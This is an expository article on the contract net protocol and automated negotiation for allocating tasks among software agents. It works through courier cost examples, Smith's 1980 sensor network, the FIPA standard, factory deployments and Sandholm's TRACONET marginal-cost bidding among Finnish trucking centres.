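# The contract net protocol and automated negotiation for allocating tasks among autonomous agents

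## The problem of sharing out tasks among independent agents

The contract net protocol is a procedure by which computer programs divide work among themselves. A program that has a task announces it, other programs reply with bids, and the first program awards the task to the bidder it prefers. Reid Smith introduced the protocol in 1980, using a simulated sensor network as the example. The protocol is a form of automated negotiation, in which programs with their own interests exchange offers until they agree or give up. Researchers have since tried such procedures with lorry deliveries, telephone engineers, robot teams and, most recently, markets of language models.

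In this literature, an agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that decides for itself what to do based on what it knows. A task is a piece of work that an agent can carry out, such as tracking a vehicle or delivering a parcel. The manager is the agent that has a task and announces it, and a contractor is an agent that bids for the task and does the work if it wins. The same agent can be the manager for one task and a contractor for another.

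### Two couriers and three parcels

Tasks are hard to share out because the cost of one usually depends on which other tasks the agent has. A delivery is little extra work for a courier who is already driving down that street, but a good deal more for one who is not. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, therefore describes the problem with a cost function for each agent, where c_i(T) is the cost to agent i of carrying out the whole set of tasks T. The function assigns a cost to every possible set of tasks rather than to each task separately. The description also includes the tasks, the agents, and an initial division of the tasks among them.

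Suppose two couriers, A and B, each have their own dispatching program. The address for parcel 1 is 2 km from A's depot and 5 km from B's. The addresses for parcels 2 and 3 are 2 km apart, and each is 4 km from the first address, 5 km from A's depot and 3 km from B's. Driving costs one euro per kilometre, and each courier takes the shortest round trip.

| Parcels carried | Cost to A (€) | Cost to B (€) |
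|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 1 and 3 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 and 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 13 | 14 |

Parcel 1 costs agent A €4 by itself but only €1 if A already carries the other two, since the address is nearly on the way. That €1 is a marginal cost, the change in an agent's total cost when it takes on or gives up tasks. If agent i holds the set of tasks T, adding a set S costs c_i(T ∪ S) − c_i(T), and giving up a set S that it already holds saves c_i(T) − c_i(T \ S). The contract net protocol does not specify what an agent should bid, and Vidal suggests the marginal cost as a simple choice.

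An allocation specifies which agent holds each task. With n agents and m tasks, there are n^m possible allocations, so the couriers have eight.

| A carries | B carries | A's cost (€) | B's cost (€) | Total (€) | Pareto optimal without payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 13 | 0 | 13 | yes |
| none | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | yes |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 17 | yes |
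| 1, 3 | 2 | 11 | 6 | 17 | yes |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 22 | no |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 10 | 12 | 22 | no |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 10 | 12 | 22 | no |

The cheapest allocation gives parcel 1 to A and the other two to B, for €12. If the morning's orders instead leave A with parcels 2 and 3 and B with parcel 1, the couriers drive past each other and the total cost is €22.

### Deals with and without money

A deal is one agreed step from one allocation to another, with or without payments. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) defines a deal as individually rational if some set of payments that adds up to zero leaves every agent that takes part strictly better off. Suppose B hands parcel 1 to A, which saves B €10 and raises A's cost from €12 to €13. Any payment from B to A of more than €1 and less than €10 makes both better off, and at €5.50 each gains €4.50.

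The definition does not require the payment to be €5.50. Endriss and colleagues leave the choice open and assume that a deal goes ahead whenever a suitable payment exists. They add that this assumption can fail when agents keep their valuations secret, because an agent may understate its interest in the hope of a better price. Real carriers that pool their deliveries need an explicit rule for splitting the gain. *Collaborative vehicle routing* (Gansterer and Hartl, 2017) cites a 2016 review by Guajardo and Rönnqvist that identified more than 40 such rules in the literature on shared transport. The most widely applied is the Shapley value, which pays each participant its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed. With two participants, this splits the gain evenly.

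Social welfare is the sum of all agents' utilities. A courier's utility here is the money it receives, less the money it pays and the cost of its round. Payments cancel in the sum, so social welfare is highest when total cost is lowest. This is also why, as Endriss and colleagues prove, when agents can pay each other, a deal is individually rational exactly when it raises social welfare. Moving parcel 1 to A cuts the total cost from €22 to €13, which leaves €9 for the two couriers to divide. If the total had stayed the same, no payment could have made both better off.

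A now carries all three parcels, and the total cost is €1 above the minimum. No deal over a single parcel can lower it. Handing over parcel 2 or parcel 3 alone saves A €2 but costs B €6, because B must make a trip for it, and returning parcel 1 saves A €1 but costs B €10. This is a local optimum, meaning that no permitted deal improves the allocation although a better one exists. If the couriers may trade parcels 2 and 3 as a bundle, A saves €9 and B spends €8, so A can pay B €8.50 to take them, which brings the total cost to its minimum. Endriss and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent values a pair of items at 7 and another values it at 8. The first agent loses 4 or 5 by giving up either item alone, while the second gains only 3. This problem directly affects the contract net, because its classical contract moves one task at a time.

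If the agents started again from the morning's allocation but could not pay each other, A would not take parcel 1 for nothing. It would swap parcel 3 for parcel 1, though, because the swap lowers A's cost from €12 to €11 and B's from €10 to €6. Trading would then stop at a total cost of €17, because B would refuse the cheapest allocation, which lowers A's cost to €4 but raises B's to €8. If payments were allowed, A could offer B anything between €2 and €7 to take parcel 2 as well.

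The result of the swap is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can help one agent without harming another. Pareto optimality is a weak test of an allocation. Without payments, five of the couriers' eight allocations pass, including the two in which one courier does all the work, and their total costs range from €12 to €17. If the couriers can pay each other, only the €12 allocation passes, because the courier who gains from switching to it from any other allocation could compensate the one who loses and still be better off.

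The sum of utilities is also only one of several ways to judge an allocation. *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, a survey by Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues, discusses an observation satellite that several owners have paid for jointly. Average utility could be high even if one owner got no pictures, so the welfare of the worst-off agent may be the better measure there. For parcels and most other tasks, total cost is the usual choice.

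### Cooperative and self-interested agents

If A and B were two vans of one firm, A would take parcel 1 without payment, because the firm would save €9. Such cooperative agents minimise the group's cost, regardless of which agent bears it. Self-interested agents accept only what benefits them, so they need either a payment or a favourable swap. Endriss and colleagues also define an intermediate type, which agrees to any deal that leaves it no worse off, provided that some agent gains. Their result that trading without money always ends in a Pareto optimal allocation depends on this small concession. Self-interest is also distinct from autonomy, since an agent can make its own decisions and still follow rules that it accepted on joining the system.

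The self-interested agents in most of this theory are also short-sighted, accepting a deal only if it is profitable on its own. A and B could reach the €12 allocation by moving parcel 2 at a loss and then parcel 3 at a larger gain, but they reject the first move because it loses money. Cooperative couriers would not need payments, but they would get stuck at the same €13 local optimum if they considered one parcel at a time and accepted only improvements.

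### Planner, auctioneer or neighbour

Under central assignment, a planner collects both couriers' cost tables, works out the cheapest allocation and tells each courier what to carry. In an auction, the couriers submit bids, which may not reflect their true costs, and an auctioneer decides who gets what. Chevaleyre and colleagues class auctions as centralised because one party makes the final decision. In bargaining, the agents reach an allocation through a series of agreements, each needing only the consent of those involved. The contract net combines features of both. Every award is a small auction with the manager as auctioneer, but any agent may become a manager, and no agent has to see the whole allocation.

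A planner with full information can solve the couriers' problem easily, but larger problems are much harder, which is one reason to do without a planner. Ten couriers with twenty parcels have 10^20 possible allocations, and Chevaleyre and colleagues report that deciding whether any allocation reaches a given level of social welfare is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. Bargaining does not remove this difficulty, but it produces a usable allocation at every step, each better than the last, so agents that run out of time keep what they have gained.

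Private information is the harder obstacle when the agents belong to different firms. A cost table reveals where a carrier's customers are, and carriers often resist giving all of that information to a central planner, as *Collaborative electric vehicle routing with meet points* (2023) notes. They forgo some profit by resisting. In the studies that Gansterer and Hartl survey, joint planning with full information typically improves profits by 20–30% over each carrier working alone, and in one case, based on a real courier service, it cut travel cost by up to 20%. One study with uncertain demand found savings of around 4%, and another, on carbon emissions, found nearly 55%. These figures assume a planner who knows everything, so they indicate the potential gain but not how much of it carriers could capture by trading requests while revealing little. *Individually Rational Collaborative Vehicle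 Routing through Give-And-Take Exchanges* (2023) is among the papers that attempt such trades without an auction.

The usual arguments against central planning for robots concern breakdowns and change. In *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination*, Dias, Zlot and colleagues (2005) observe that a fully centralized scheme can fail if its one planner fails, needs heavy communication, and reacts slowly when a distant robot notices a change such as a closed door. Robots that trade tasks can respond on the spot. This argument is plausible, but Dias and colleagues admit that they know of no formal study of response speed for any method of coordinating robots. They also consider a central planner better for a small team in a static setting, or in one where complete information is easy to get, where a market can be both harder to build and worse in its results.

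### Convergence and efficiency

"Convergence" has two meanings in work on negotiation. The first is that an exchange of offers ends in an agreement. A and B may haggle over the price for parcel 1 and settle at €4, or each may hold out for nearly the whole €9 gain and walk away from a deal that would have suited both. Chevaleyre and colleagues warn that overly aggressive strategies can have that effect. The second meaning is that a series of deals ends at the best allocation. The couriers who traded single parcels agreed on a price but stopped at €13, so they converged only in the first sense. Tuomas Sandholm proved in 1998 that agents who can pay each other, and who keep making individually rational deals of any size and shape, always end at the lowest total cost.

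The most direct measure of efficiency is how far a result is above that lowest total. The couriers' €13 is 8% above it, and the €17 they reached without money is 42% above. In a large problem nobody may know the lowest total, so studies often report the saving over the starting point instead. That saving can be large even when much more could be saved.

The effort of reaching an allocation also matters, and it can be measured in deals or in messages. Chevaleyre and colleagues report that if costs are additive, so that no task affects the cost of another, the shortest route between two allocations never needs more than m individually rational deals over single tasks, where m is the number of tasks. With arbitrary cost functions, the shortest such route can be far longer. The lower bound they cite for the worst case, (77/256)·2^m − 1, exceeds 315,000 deals for twenty tasks. The number of messages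 grows with the number of agents that hear each announcement. A task offered to fifty contractors may draw fifty bids, of which forty-nine fail.

Finally, some tasks may go unassigned. The formal definition of an allocation assigns every task to an agent, but a real courier with a full van may not bid. If parcel 1 is left at the depot in the cheapest allocation, the total cost falls from €12 to €8, so a cost figure means little without the number of undelivered parcels.

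## The sensor network of 1980 and the original protocol

Reid Smith wrote the contract net protocol for networked processors that work together on one large problem, not for rivals such as the two couriers. None of the processors has enough information to solve the problem alone. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) calls them nodes. They share no memory, any node can send a message to any other, and they spend most of their time computing rather than communicating. New tasks keep appearing as the work goes on, so nobody can schedule them all beforehand. A node with a task has to find the most suitable idle node, and an idle node has to find a suitable task. Smith calls this the connection problem.

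A good solution balances the load across the nodes, which Smith called resource allocation. It also keeps the network working on tasks that are likely to be useful, which he called focus. Focus matters in artificial intelligence because a program searching for an answer generates many tasks, and many of them turn out not to help.

The obvious answer is a central dispatcher. Randall Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, object that, besides being a single point of failure, it would eventually receive requests for decisions faster than it could handle them. Smith's alternative was for nodes with tasks and nodes without them to look for each other at the same time, through what he called negotiation. In his definition, negotiation has four components:

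- It is a local process without central control.
- Information flows in both directions.
- Each party evaluates that information from its own point of view.
- The final agreement comes about by mutual selection.

In the original protocol, a contractor chooses which task to bid for and a manager chooses among the bids, but neither makes a counter-offer.

Bidding among computers also had a precedent in the Distributed Computing System of the early 1970s, where a request for bids gave a program's name and the memory it needed, and a bid stated how much memory a machine had to spare. Smith wanted messages that could describe any kind of task and any kind of bidder. He had been publishing on the idea since 1977, and he tested it in a simulator called CNET, written in a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The listings in *Contract Net Code and Sample Output* (1978) date some of its functions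 to September and October of that year.

### The signal task

Smith's main example is a simulated network of sensors and processors, spread over a large area, that maintains a map of the vehicle traffic there. One of its jobs, the signal task, is to gather sensor data and extract features such as the frequency and strength of a sound. The managers for this task are nodes with plenty of processing power but no sensors, and the contractors are sensor nodes, which have little processing power.

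A manager works best with contractors that are well spread over its area and have a good mix of sensor types, while a sensor node works best with the nearest manager, because communication is more reliable over short distances. The protocol has to match them although neither has the other's location in advance.

In Smith's example, node 25 is a manager and broadcasts a task announcement with four main slots.

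| Slot | Content of node 25's announcement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility specification | The bidder must have a sensor and be in area A | Stops unsuitable nodes from bidding |
| Task abstraction | A signal task, with the manager at 47°N 17°E | Allows nodes to rank this task against others |
| Bid specification | Give your position and the name and type of each sensor | Keeps bids short and comparable |
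| Expiration time | 28 February 1979, 17:30 GMT | Sets the deadline for bids |

A sensor node that receives the announcement checks whether it is eligible. If so, it adds the announcement to a list ranked by distance to the manager. It waits before bidding, because a nearer manager may still announce a task. It then sends a bid to the nearest manager it has heard from, just before that manager's deadline.

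Waiting also reduces the number of messages. If four managers in an area announce signal tasks and forty sensor nodes each bid only to the nearest manager, the managers receive 40 bids in total, rather than the 160 they would receive if every node bid to every manager.

Node 42's bid gives its position and lists three sensors, S1 and S2 of type S and T1 of type T. Node 25 compares the bids and chooses a set of bidders that together cover its area with a suitable variety of sensors, so a single announcement can lead to several contracts. Its award to node 42 asks for data from S1 and S2 only. (The coordinates are purely illustrative, since they put the two nodes more than 2,000 km apart.)

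For other tasks the manager does not have to wait for the deadline. It ranks each bid as it arrives and can award the contract as soon as one is satisfactory. If the deadline passes without an award, it can take the best bid so far or announce the task again, either at once or after a wait. A late bid does little harm, since at worst the task goes to a less suitable contractor.

A contractor sends its results to the manager in reports. An interim report delivers one result, after which the contractor pauses until the manager tells it to continue. A final report ends the contract. The manager can also send a termination message, which stops the contract and all its outstanding subcontracts.

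### Contracts within contracts

Subcontracts are common because a contractor can split its task and announce the parts, becoming the manager for them. The whole sensor network starts up this way. A monitor node, responsible for the final map, has the names of the nodes that could map individual areas but not their positions. It announces the area task only to those nodes and requests their positions in the bids. It then uses the replies to divide the territory into areas of roughly equal size and awards them.

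Each area contractor then looks for group contractors, which combine related signals, such as those whose frequencies are multiples of the same base frequency. The group contractors then act as managers and announce the signal task. When the network is running, results travel up the same chain. If a new group of signals does not match any known vehicle, the area contractor awards a new vehicle contract, and the node that receives it announces the tasks of classifying and locating the vehicle. Locating it is simple triangulation, so that task goes to the first bidder.

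This start-up procedure does not depend on the number or location of the nodes. That is its main attraction for a network whose equipment may fail or change, although Davis and Smith admit that they chose the example's details to show as many features of the protocol as possible.

*Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (Smith, 1980) uses subcontracting for a chess puzzle in which N queens must stand on an N × N board without attacking each other. The first processor creates N boards, each with one queen in a different row of the first column, and announces each board as a task. A contractor creates a new board for each permissible row in the next column, adds a queen there, and announces the new boards as tasks. A processor that completes a board or gets stuck reports to its manager. Once a manager has enough solutions, it terminates the remaining subcontracts and reports to its own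 manager.

Smith also calculated how much time such a search could save. Suppose every position has b successors and the search goes d levels deep, which gives n positions in total, including the starting one. Let t_g be the time needed to generate one position and t_c the time needed to hand it to another processor. If choosing which position to extend takes negligible time, the speedup of a complete search over a single processor is approximately

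(n − 1) / (b·d + (d − 1)·t_c/t_g).

If each position has two successors and the search goes three levels below the first position, there are 15 positions in all. One processor takes 14 time units to generate the other 14. The network takes 6 if handing over a position takes no time, so it is 2.3 times as fast. If handing over a position takes as long as generating one, the network needs 8 units and the speedup falls to 1.75. The contract net therefore suits tasks that are large compared with the messages needed to assign them. The formula also assumes that a free processor is always available, so it indicates the potential speedup of a distributed search rather than the speedup CNET achieved.

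### What each design choice costs

Smith called several of his choices in CNET tentative. The most consequential is that bids are binding, so a contractor cannot refuse an award. Since a contractor may have more than one bid outstanding, it can win several tasks at once, which it queues in the order the awards arrive.

An idle node may bid for a ten-minute task and, a moment later, for another of the same length. If it wins both, the second task waits ten minutes, even if another node that bid for it is idle. An urgent task can also have to wait for a trivial one to finish, because CNET does not interrupt running contracts. Smith was still looking for a rule for when to interrupt them.

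Smith considered two ways to prevent multiple awards. Contractors could be free to refuse, as in the Distributed Computing System, but then every award would need at least one more message to confirm it, and several more if one bidder after another refused. Or each node could have only one bid outstanding, but it might then sit idle until the deadline and still lose. Smith judged both options worse than the occasional queue. That judgement is reasonable when nodes bid for one or two tasks at a time, but binding bids cause much more trouble when many managers announce tasks at once.

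CNET does not notify losing bidders. Notice would let them start looking for other work sooner, but with several bidders per task the extra messages would add up quickly. It would also help only when the manager made the award before the deadline, since a bidder that has heard nothing by the deadline can infer that it has lost.

Finally, the protocol allows only idle nodes to bid, and a node may submit at most one bid each time an announcement arrives or expires. This limits traffic and keeps a node from committing to far more work than it can do. But an announcement may draw no bids even though many nodes could do the task later, and the manager cannot tell why.

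### When nobody bids, or nobody needs to

Smith's remedy for unexplained silence is the immediate response bid. The manager repeats its announcement and asks nodes to answer at once, even if they are not idle. A node that cannot or will not bid replies with one of three codes, and each calls for a different reaction:

- BUSY means that the node is eligible but occupied. If all nodes are busy, the manager should wait and announce the task again.
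- INELIGIBLE means that the node does not meet the criteria. If this applies to all of them, waiting is pointless and the manager may have to relax its criteria.
- LOW RANKING means that the node prefers other tasks. The manager can try again when those are finished, or do the task itself when it has time.

A manager that has already selected a node can skip the bidding and send it a directed contract. Because the node has not bid, it has not committed to the task and may refuse. It replies with an acceptance or with a refusal that gives the reason.

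In a node-available message, a free node describes its capabilities and the tasks it would accept, reversing the usual procedure in which managers announce tasks. This helps when almost every node is busy, because task announcements then mostly go unanswered and clog the channel. A manager with a waiting task checks that the node can do the task and would accept it, then sends a directed contract. If several tasks match, the manager picks the oldest, which is the least likely to find a contractor through the usual procedure. Each node in CNET decides whether to bid or volunteer based on how its own recent announcements have fared, a method that Smith himself called rudimentary.

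### Counting the messages

Smith discusses message traffic throughout but does not give a formula for the number of messages one task takes, though it can be worked out from his message types. Suppose n contractors receive an announcement, all of them bid, and the winner sends one final report. On a broadcast channel, this takes one announcement, n bids, one award and one report, or n + 3 messages. If the manager has to address each contractor separately, the announcement alone takes n messages.

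| Procedure | Number of messages | With 50 contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast announcement | n + 3 | 53 |
| Separate announcements | 2n + 2 | 102 |
| Separate announcements, with notice to losers | 3n + 1 | 151 |
| Directed contract, accepted | 3 | 3 |
| Node-available broadcast, then directed contract | 4 | 4 |

These are upper limits for the first three rows because busy and ineligible nodes stay silent. If only five of the fifty contractors are idle and eligible, a broadcast announcement leads to eight messages. The eligibility specification and the rule about idle nodes therefore account for most of the reduction in traffic. Requesting an immediate response bid can undo that reduction because every node may then reply.

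### What Smith left open

The protocol fixes the order of the messages and the kind of information in each slot, but the user has to supply the content and write procedures for each type of task that rank announcements, decide whether to bid, and rank bids. CNET's defaults are crude. A node prefers the task it heard about most recently, and a manager prefers the bidder that needs the least additional information to do the job. A bid in Smith's examples describes what a node can do, not what the work would cost it. Setting bids by marginal cost came later.

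Smith could leave the price out because his nodes are cooperative. Davis and Smith write of systems "perfectly willing to accommodate one another", and the protocol does not check whether a bidder has the sensors it lists. Trusting bidders is safe when one designer builds the whole network, but rival firms would have reason to exaggerate.

Cooperation does not guarantee a good allocation either. Davis and Smith illustrate this with two managers, A and B, who both receive bids from contractors X and Y. Manager A rates X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8, while B rates X at 0.8 and Y at only 0.2. If each contractor can take only one task, giving X to A leaves B with Y, for a combined rating of 1.1. Giving Y to A and X to B would raise the total to 1.6, though A's contractor would be rated 0.1 lower. Neither manager can identify this better allocation because neither has the other's ratings. Under CNET's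 rules, X might even receive both awards and queue one task while Y stays idle.

Managers could avoid the problem by exchanging their ratings before every award, but Davis and Smith point out that this would replace poor matches with delays and crowded channels. Matches can also be poor because a better bid or task may turn up just after a node has committed itself. Davis and Smith did not try to guarantee the best match. They report, without giving figures, that imperfect matching did not seriously degrade performance in "the small set of experiments" they had run.

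In his main paper, Smith does not measure his protocol against any other method, such as the Distributed Computing System or a central scheduler, on the same tasks. He argues that it needs fewer messages and less waiting than the Distributed Computing System, and he says that his rule for when to bid had worked well so far, but no one knew how close the protocol's allocations came to the best available. The case for the protocol in 1980 therefore rested on its design. It could keep working when a node failed, because the manager could detect the failure and announce the task again, and a new node could join by listening to announcements and bidding.

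### The FIPA standard

Two decades later, a standards body turned the protocol into a common format that programs from different developers could use. FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, was an association of companies and universities registered in Geneva, with 56 members in June 2002. That December it gave its Contract Net Interaction Protocol the status of a standard. The manager is now the "initiator" and the contractors are "participants", and the exchange runs as follows:

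1. The manager sends a call for proposals to the contractors. It describes the task, any conditions, and a deadline for replies.
2. Each contractor replies with a proposal or a refusal. A proposal states the contractor's own terms, such as a price or a completion time.
3. After the deadline, the manager evaluates the proposals. It may accept one, several or none, and it sends a rejection to every contractor whose proposal it does not accept.
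4. A contractor whose proposal the manager accepts is committed to the task. When it has finished, it says so or sends the result, and if it cannot finish, it sends a failure message.

FIPA describes this as a minor modification of the original, but it reverses two of the ways Smith saved messages. Contractors that do not want the task must now send a refusal, and the manager must tell the losers that they have lost. If n contractors all make proposals and one wins, the exchange takes 3n + 1 messages, or 151 for fifty contractors. The extra messages mean that the manager does not have to guess why a contractor is silent, and that a rejected contractor can offer its capacity elsewhere. However, a contractor is still bound by its proposal until the manager decides, and the standard does not require it to be idle when it makes the proposal, so it can still win too many tasks.

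Price is also more central than it was in the original protocol. FIPA assumes that the manager wants to optimise some function of the task, usually the price, but possibly the time to completion or a fair distribution of the work. It again leaves programmers to decide how a contractor sets its price, and to handle most of what goes wrong in practice. For example, the manager can cancel at any point, but the standard explicitly does not cover the effects of cancelling work that has already begun.

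Programmers could soon implement the standard in a few lines of code. JADE, a toolkit for building agents in Java, provides a ready-made class, *ContractNetInitiator*, for the manager's side of the exchange. The programmer writes a method that prepares the calls for proposals and can leave the sequence of messages to the toolkit. The same sequence of call, proposal and award has since reappeared in protocols for language-model agents.

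### Contract nets in factories

Factories took up the idea long before FIPA did. A factory has many machines with overlapping abilities, and breakdowns quickly make any fixed schedule obsolete. H. Van Dyke Parunak's *Manufacturing Experience with the Contract Net* (1987) describes YAMS, a control system that divides up factory work through a negotiation protocol like Smith's. Parunak was still implementing it at the time, and stresses that a factory floor differs from the settings where others had tried contract nets.

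*A Distributed Knowledge-Based Approach to Flexible Automation* (Shaw and Whinston, 1987) describes a factory divided into cells, each a group of machines controlled by its own computer. A cell's bid is the total time it would need to process the task. Awarding the task to the lowest bidder therefore amounts to the familiar scheduling rule of giving priority to the shortest processing time.

In Shaw and Whinston's worked example, a job has three tasks, and the third can start only when the first two are finished. Cell 2 wins the first task with a bid of 9 time units and cell 4 wins the second with a bid of 8, so they work in parallel. For the third task, cells 3, 4 and 5 bid 9, 8 and 4, and cell 5 wins. The job takes 9 + 4 = 13 units of processing, plus two rounds of bidding, awarding and transport. The bids exclude time spent in queues, and all cells are treated as equally far apart. Shaw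 and Whinston note that adding travel and expected waiting time to the processing time in each bid generally gives better results.

The best-documented factory system is the one DaimlerChrysler built for cylinder heads at its plant in Stuttgart-Untertürkheim, described in *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000). Each workpiece has a software agent that acts as the manager and auctions off the next operations as soon as the workpiece enters the system or leaves a machine. The machines are the contractors. Conveyors run forwards and backwards past all of them, so a workpiece can bypass a machine that is busy or broken.

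A machine bids if it can perform at least the next operation and its count of workpieces is below a fixed limit. The count includes workpieces waiting for the machine and those it has finished that do not yet have a next machine. The bid contains this count and the number of consecutive operations the machine can perform. The workpiece chooses the machine with the lowest count and uses the number of operations only to break ties. A busy machine can therefore bid, whereas Smith's rule allows only idle nodes to do so.

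Because finished workpieces count toward a machine's limit, the line can reduce intake after a breakdown without the conveyors having to jam first. If a machine further down the line breaks, workpieces pile up behind the previous machine until it reaches its limit and stops bidding. The backlog then spreads back one machine at a time to the entrance, which admits no more workpieces than the line can handle.

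But the same rule could stop the line. Suppose machines 1 and 2 are both full, and each holds a finished workpiece that only the other can process next. Neither would bid, so neither workpiece could move. Bussmann and Schild solve this by letting a full machine bid with a warning. A workpiece accepts such a bid only if it has no other bids and the move goes against the main direction of production. The machine must then take the workpiece despite its limit. They prove that this prevents deadlocks and that the total number of workpieces stays within the sum of the limits, provided, for the second result, that work can enter each loop of machines at only one point. The basic auction still does not guarantee that every workpiece will eventually get a machine, so the working system needed an additional mechanism for fairness.

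DaimlerChrysler tested the method in simulations with real product types, processing times and breakdown patterns. In a typical run, 36 machines worked for 63 hours and finished an average of 70.54 workpieces an hour, against a theoretical maximum of 70.73. That is 99.7% of the optimum, a shortfall of about 12 workpieces over the run. Bussmann and Schild report that tests on the physical line confirmed the simulations, but they give no figures for those tests. They also tried a less regular production process with single items of different types. They describe its performance as satisfactory, but the process was too complex for them to calculate the optimum.

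The company's existing lines achieved at most 75% of their theoretical throughput at the time. The difference is not all due to the auction, because the new line also had more flexible conveyors and machines that could stand in for each other. A fair test of the protocol would have compared it with a central scheduler on the same equipment. It also helped that one company designed all the agents. This meant no machine could gain from a false bid, so Bussmann and Schild chose a simple auction.

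The line ran for five years, until production of that cylinder head ended, but DaimlerChrysler did not install a second one. The flexible conveyors were expensive, and a typical line makes only two or three major variants of a product at a time. For so few variants, cheaper systems in which overhead gantries load the machines could bring similar productivity gains, so the company installed those instead.

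## Five trucking centres in Finland that bid by marginal cost

Smith's protocol left users to decide what a bid should contain and when a manager should accept it. Tuomas Sandholm used prices to settle both questions. His paper *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations* (1993) describes TRACONET, a system in which the dispatch centres of different trucking companies buy and sell deliveries automatically. He tested it on a week of real data from five centres around Finland, three owned by one company and two by another.

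Each centre handles the deliveries from certain factories with its own vehicles, which differ in cost per kilometre and in their limits on weight, volume, distance and driving time. The centres' areas overlap considerably, so several centres could often make the same delivery. A program at each centre first plans routes for the centre's own deliveries and then looks for trades that would lower its costs. Each trade takes effect at once, and every centre can always carry out the deliveries it holds. The companies therefore have a workable plan throughout, even as trucks leave and new orders arrive.

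### Announcing, bidding, awarding and taking awards

Let f(T) be the cost of the cheapest routes on which a centre can make the set of deliveries T, and let T_cur be the set it currently holds. Giving away a set of deliveries S saves the centre a marginal cost of c_rem(S) = f(T_cur) − f(T_cur \ S), and taking on a set S adds a marginal cost of c_add(S) = f(T_cur ∪ S) − f(T_cur).

The program has four components, and a trade passes through them as follows:

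1. The manager's announcer picks a set S and states the most the centre would pay another to take it, c_max = c_rem(S). It sends the announcement only to centres in whose main area the delivery ends.
2. The contractor's bidder works out c_add(S). If this is below c_max, it sends a bid b = c_add(S). Otherwise it does not reply.
3. The manager's awarder waits for a fixed time and takes the lowest bid. It can then recalculate the saving and make the award only if c_rem(S) > b. It notifies all the other centres that received the announcement that they have lost.
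4. The contractor's award taker adds S to the centre's deliveries and routes.

Suppose a northern centre, acting as manager, would save €90 by giving up a delivery to a southern town. Two southern centres could add it to their routes for €50 and €65. Both bid those amounts, and the €50 bid wins. In Sandholm's experiment, the price was halfway between the manager's maximum and the winning bid, so here the manager would pay €70 and each side would gain €20. If the manager had meanwhile taken on another delivery to the same town, dropping the first might save it only €40, less than the lowest bid, and it would not award the contract.

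Sandholm notes that paying the winner exactly its bid would be closer to how competing companies contract. But a contractor that bids its marginal cost would then make no profit, so it would have reason to bid more. Vidal defends marginal-cost bids by arguing that competition eventually drives prices down to that level. Competition is weak among five centres, particularly when an announcement goes only to those near the destination.

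The maximum price in an announcement does not bind the manager, so a rough estimate is good enough. If the price is too low, centres that could have made a useful trade do not bid. If it is too high, the manager receives bids it will not accept. The awarder's estimate matters more because an award transfers the delivery.

### Choosing what to announce

The simplest announcer picks one delivery at random. One delivery is often too few, for the same reason that the couriers who traded single parcels got stuck at €13.

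TRACONET's more refined announcers use rules of thumb to look for such combinations. One announcer offers two deliveries, d1 and d2, together if their stops are next to each other on the route and c_rem({d1, d2}) > α · c_rem({d1}), where the designer chooses the constant α. With α = 2, for example, courier A would announce parcels 2 and 3 together, since giving up both saved €9 and giving up parcel 2 alone saved only €2.

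Agents that trade larger bundles must still consider smaller ones. Sandholm calls an allocation k-optimal if no profitable contract for k tasks remains between any two agents. The couriers' €13 allocation is 1-optimal but not 2-optimal. If B holds all three parcels, at a cost of €14, the allocation is 2-optimal but not 1-optimal. Handing any two parcels to A raises the total to at least €17, but handing over parcel 1 alone lowers it to €12. Sandholm's later work on contract types, including swaps, grew out of this difficulty.

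An announcer may also re-offer a delivery that nobody took the first time. Sandholm found that this gave better results but made the negotiations considerably longer. He did not consider the extra time a serious problem, since the trucks could be making other deliveries in the meantime.

### Pricing a bid while others are pending

Like Smith's original protocol, TRACONET makes bids binding and lets a centre have several open at once. Smith accepted the queues that this causes, but it causes another problem when bids contain prices, because the cost of a delivery depends on which of the centre's other bids win.

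Suppose a centre's current routes cost €500, and it has open bids for deliveries Y and Z when another centre announces delivery X. Y goes to the same village as X. Z is bulky, and the van that takes it has no room for X.

| Pending bids that win | Cost without X (€) | Cost with X (€) | Marginal cost of X (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 560 | 60 |
| Y | 555 | 570 | 15 |
| Z | 530 | 650 | 120 |
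| Y and Z | 645 | 675 | 30 |

The marginal cost of X is therefore anywhere from €15 to €120. In general, if B is the set of pending bids that could still win alongside the new one, the lower bound is the smallest value of

f(T_cur ∪ W ∪ S) − f(T_cur ∪ W)

over all the combinations of bids from B that might win, where W is the set of deliveries in the winning combination. The upper bound is the largest value. Sandholm calls a bid at the lower bound opportunistic and a bid at the upper bound safe.

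If the manager's maximum price is €100, a safe bidder does not bid, although it would have made money in three of the four cases. An opportunistic bidder offers €15 and, if it wins, receives €57.50, halfway between its bid and the maximum. It makes money if it also wins Y, but loses €2.50 if it wins neither Y nor Z, and €62.50 if it wins Z but not Y. Opportunistic pricing leads to more trades and faster negotiations, while safe pricing guarantees that a centre's costs never rise.

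Calculating either bound exactly is slow. Ten pending bids for separate deliveries can win or lose in 1,024 combinations, and each combination requires solving two routing problems, which take exponentially longer as they grow. TRACONET therefore calculates as if none of the pending bids will win, which is reasonable when there are many centres because most bids then lose. It also estimates the cost of a delivery by adding the new stop to the existing routes without rearranging them. Sandholm calls this approach semi-opportunistic.

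In the example, TRACONET would bid €60 for X and receive €80. If it then also won Z, X would cost it €120, a loss of €40. The manager would gain only €20, so the trade would raise the two centres' total cost by €20. A mistaken bid can therefore make the whole allocation worse, as well as move money between the companies.

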